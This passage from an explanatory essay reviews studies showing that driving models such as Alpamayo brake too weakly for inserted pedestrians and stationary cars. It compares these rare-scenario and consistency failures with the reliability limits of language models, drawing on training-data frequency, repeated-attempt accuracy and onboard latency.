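Later models still have this problem. In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) inserted a pedestrian or a stationary car into real scenes, in the path of a car moving at up to 25 miles an hour. Only the object and its shadow changed, so any change in the planned path had to come from them. All six models reacted weakly. The best result came from Alpamayo 1.5 with a standing pedestrian two seconds ahead, and 62% of its plans were still unsafe. At 25 miles an hour, the car would have had about 22 metres to stop, and an emergency stop takes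 about 8.

Alpamayo's written reasoning usually mentioned inserted pedestrians and included slowing or stopping, but the planned path then braked too little. Alpamayo 1.5 described stationary cars as stationary only 33% of the time and Alpamayo 2 only 24%, perhaps because the car ahead is usually moving in the training data. A larger share of recordings with stationary cars might reduce that error, but would hardly help with the weak braking for pedestrians, since the model had usually already identified them.

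In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) fixed much of the pedestrian type of failure without retraining. When they imposed the missing constraint while Alpamayo 1.5 was generating its path, the share of plans that ran into the obstacle's space fell from 58.1% to 14.5%. The network could already produce a safe stop, but its perception of the obstacle had too little influence on the braking.

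Theodoridis and colleagues tried training instead, on a smaller model, ReCogDrive. They made 11,742 edited scenes with an obstacle in the path and gave each an artificial target path in which the car brakes. They added the same number of ordinary scenes, and the same number with the objects beside the path so that the model would not learn to brake for anything that looked pasted in. They trained only the part of the network that produces the path, for 276 steps.

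| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in safe plans when the model can see the inserted pedestrian or car | 0.5 points | 41.4 points |
| The same for animals, which were absent from the training scenes | 0.1 points | 28.1 points |
| Safe plans in unedited images of a real stopped vehicle | 6.8% | 54.2% |
| Ordinary driving score, out of 100 | 86.2 | 86.0 |

The results for animals are the most interesting in the table because they suggest that a network may need examples of the right response, such as hard braking, more than examples of every object. If so, the long tail is much shorter than a count of configurations suggests, since countless rare scenarios call for only a few responses. The gain is still far from a solution. Nearly half of the plans for real stopped vehicles were unsafe, although some of those collisions may have been unavoidable. Braking also isn't always the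 right response. A school bus or a worker holding a stop sign, for example, requires the car to decide when to go.

More training of the usual kind made ReCogDrive's reactions worse. Over three training stages, its ordinary driving score rose from 84.1 to 90.8, while the benefit of seeing a stationary car ahead fell from 10.4 points to 3.3 at low speed. The first drop coincided with a change in the network's design, so training may not explain all of it. Training by trial and reward would not easily have restored the reaction. In a separate test of 300 hazardous scenes with 32 attempts at each, the model tried safe plans so rarely that this kind of training would have reinforced one in only 1.3% of the scenes.

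### How often a concept appears in the training data

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao and colleagues (2024) found a similar dependence on examples in image-text models. Accuracy on a concept rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of times it appeared in the training data, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the number of examples by the same factor. In the earlier illustration, FSD driving yielded 15 usable recordings of the fire engine a year. At that rate, collecting 150 would take ten years, and collecting the 1,500 needed for a second equal gain in accuracy would take 100.

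Kandpal and colleagues reported in 2022 that language models answered factual questions more accurately when their training data contained more documents relevant to the question. They also found that letting a model look up documents made it depend less on what it had memorised. A chatbot can therefore search for a fact that was rare in its training data, but searching doesn't help a car that has two seconds to interpret a shape on the road.

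Both studies are too old to show what current models can do, and neither proves that a low count alone causes the errors, since rare concepts may also be harder. The 2026 driving results also limit the comparison. A standard object detector found 99.3% of the objects that Theodoridis and colleagues inserted, so pedestrians and cars were not rare for the networks in the sense that Udandarao and colleagues measured. The driving models lacked training in reacting to them at close range.

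### Right once and right every time

In current language models, even a very high average score can hide inconsistent answers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam above them. The prompts came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and variants.

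These models solved every group at least once in several attempts, so they had the ability. A scaling curve fitted to single attempts would suggest that little remained to fix. Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had got wrong, so the 86% is not an everyday failure rate. About 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did on text.

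A chatbot that answers correctly on the second try may be good enough for its user, but a car has to handle a red light correctly the first time. If a car handled 99.9% of red lights correctly and met ten a day, it would fail about once every 100 days.

### How far the comparison goes

A driving system also has little time to compute each decision. Nvidia reports that Alpamayo-R1 takes 99 milliseconds to get from input to planned path. An automatically written summary in Nvidia's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) gives 160 to 190 milliseconds for a newer model meant for use in cars. A car at 70 miles an hour travels five to six metres in that time. Some methods that make language models more reliable, such as spending minutes checking their own work, are therefore too slow for driving.

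The newer Nvidia model has 2 billion parameters and saves computing power by writing out its reasoning only when needed. In the *Alpamayo-R1* experiments, a model with 7 billion parameters had 11% less path error than one with half a billion. A chatbot's developer can move every user to a larger model overnight, so driving failures that persist because cars have old computers are weak evidence about AI in data centres.

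Failures are also easier to find in chatbots than in driving software. The user reads the answer and may post a silly one online, and Kelly and colleagues drew their first categories from such posts. A driver usually can't tell that the software has lost track of a truck until the car does something odd. But public posts favour errors that look absurd. A plausible but wrong dose of a medicine is less likely to go viral, so developers of language models also have to find errors that nobody has reported.

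The lesson about averages applies best to language models that act without a person checking each step. Kelly and colleagues note that many automated workflows and critical tasks require high confidence that the model will not fail. Developers of these models, like carmakers, need to know which kinds of task fail repeatedly, and a larger training set and a better average score don't show this.

The slow progress on rare driving failures is much weaker evidence about mathematics and programming, where a model can generate its own problems and a proof checker or test program can check the answers. Sutton described a similar situation in Go. The same generation of models that miscounts coffee mugs has produced computer-checked mathematics on the Navier–Stokes equations. Driving is a better guide to household robots and other machines that must act immediately on what their cameras record, because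 they also lack an easy and reliable way to check whether an action was right.
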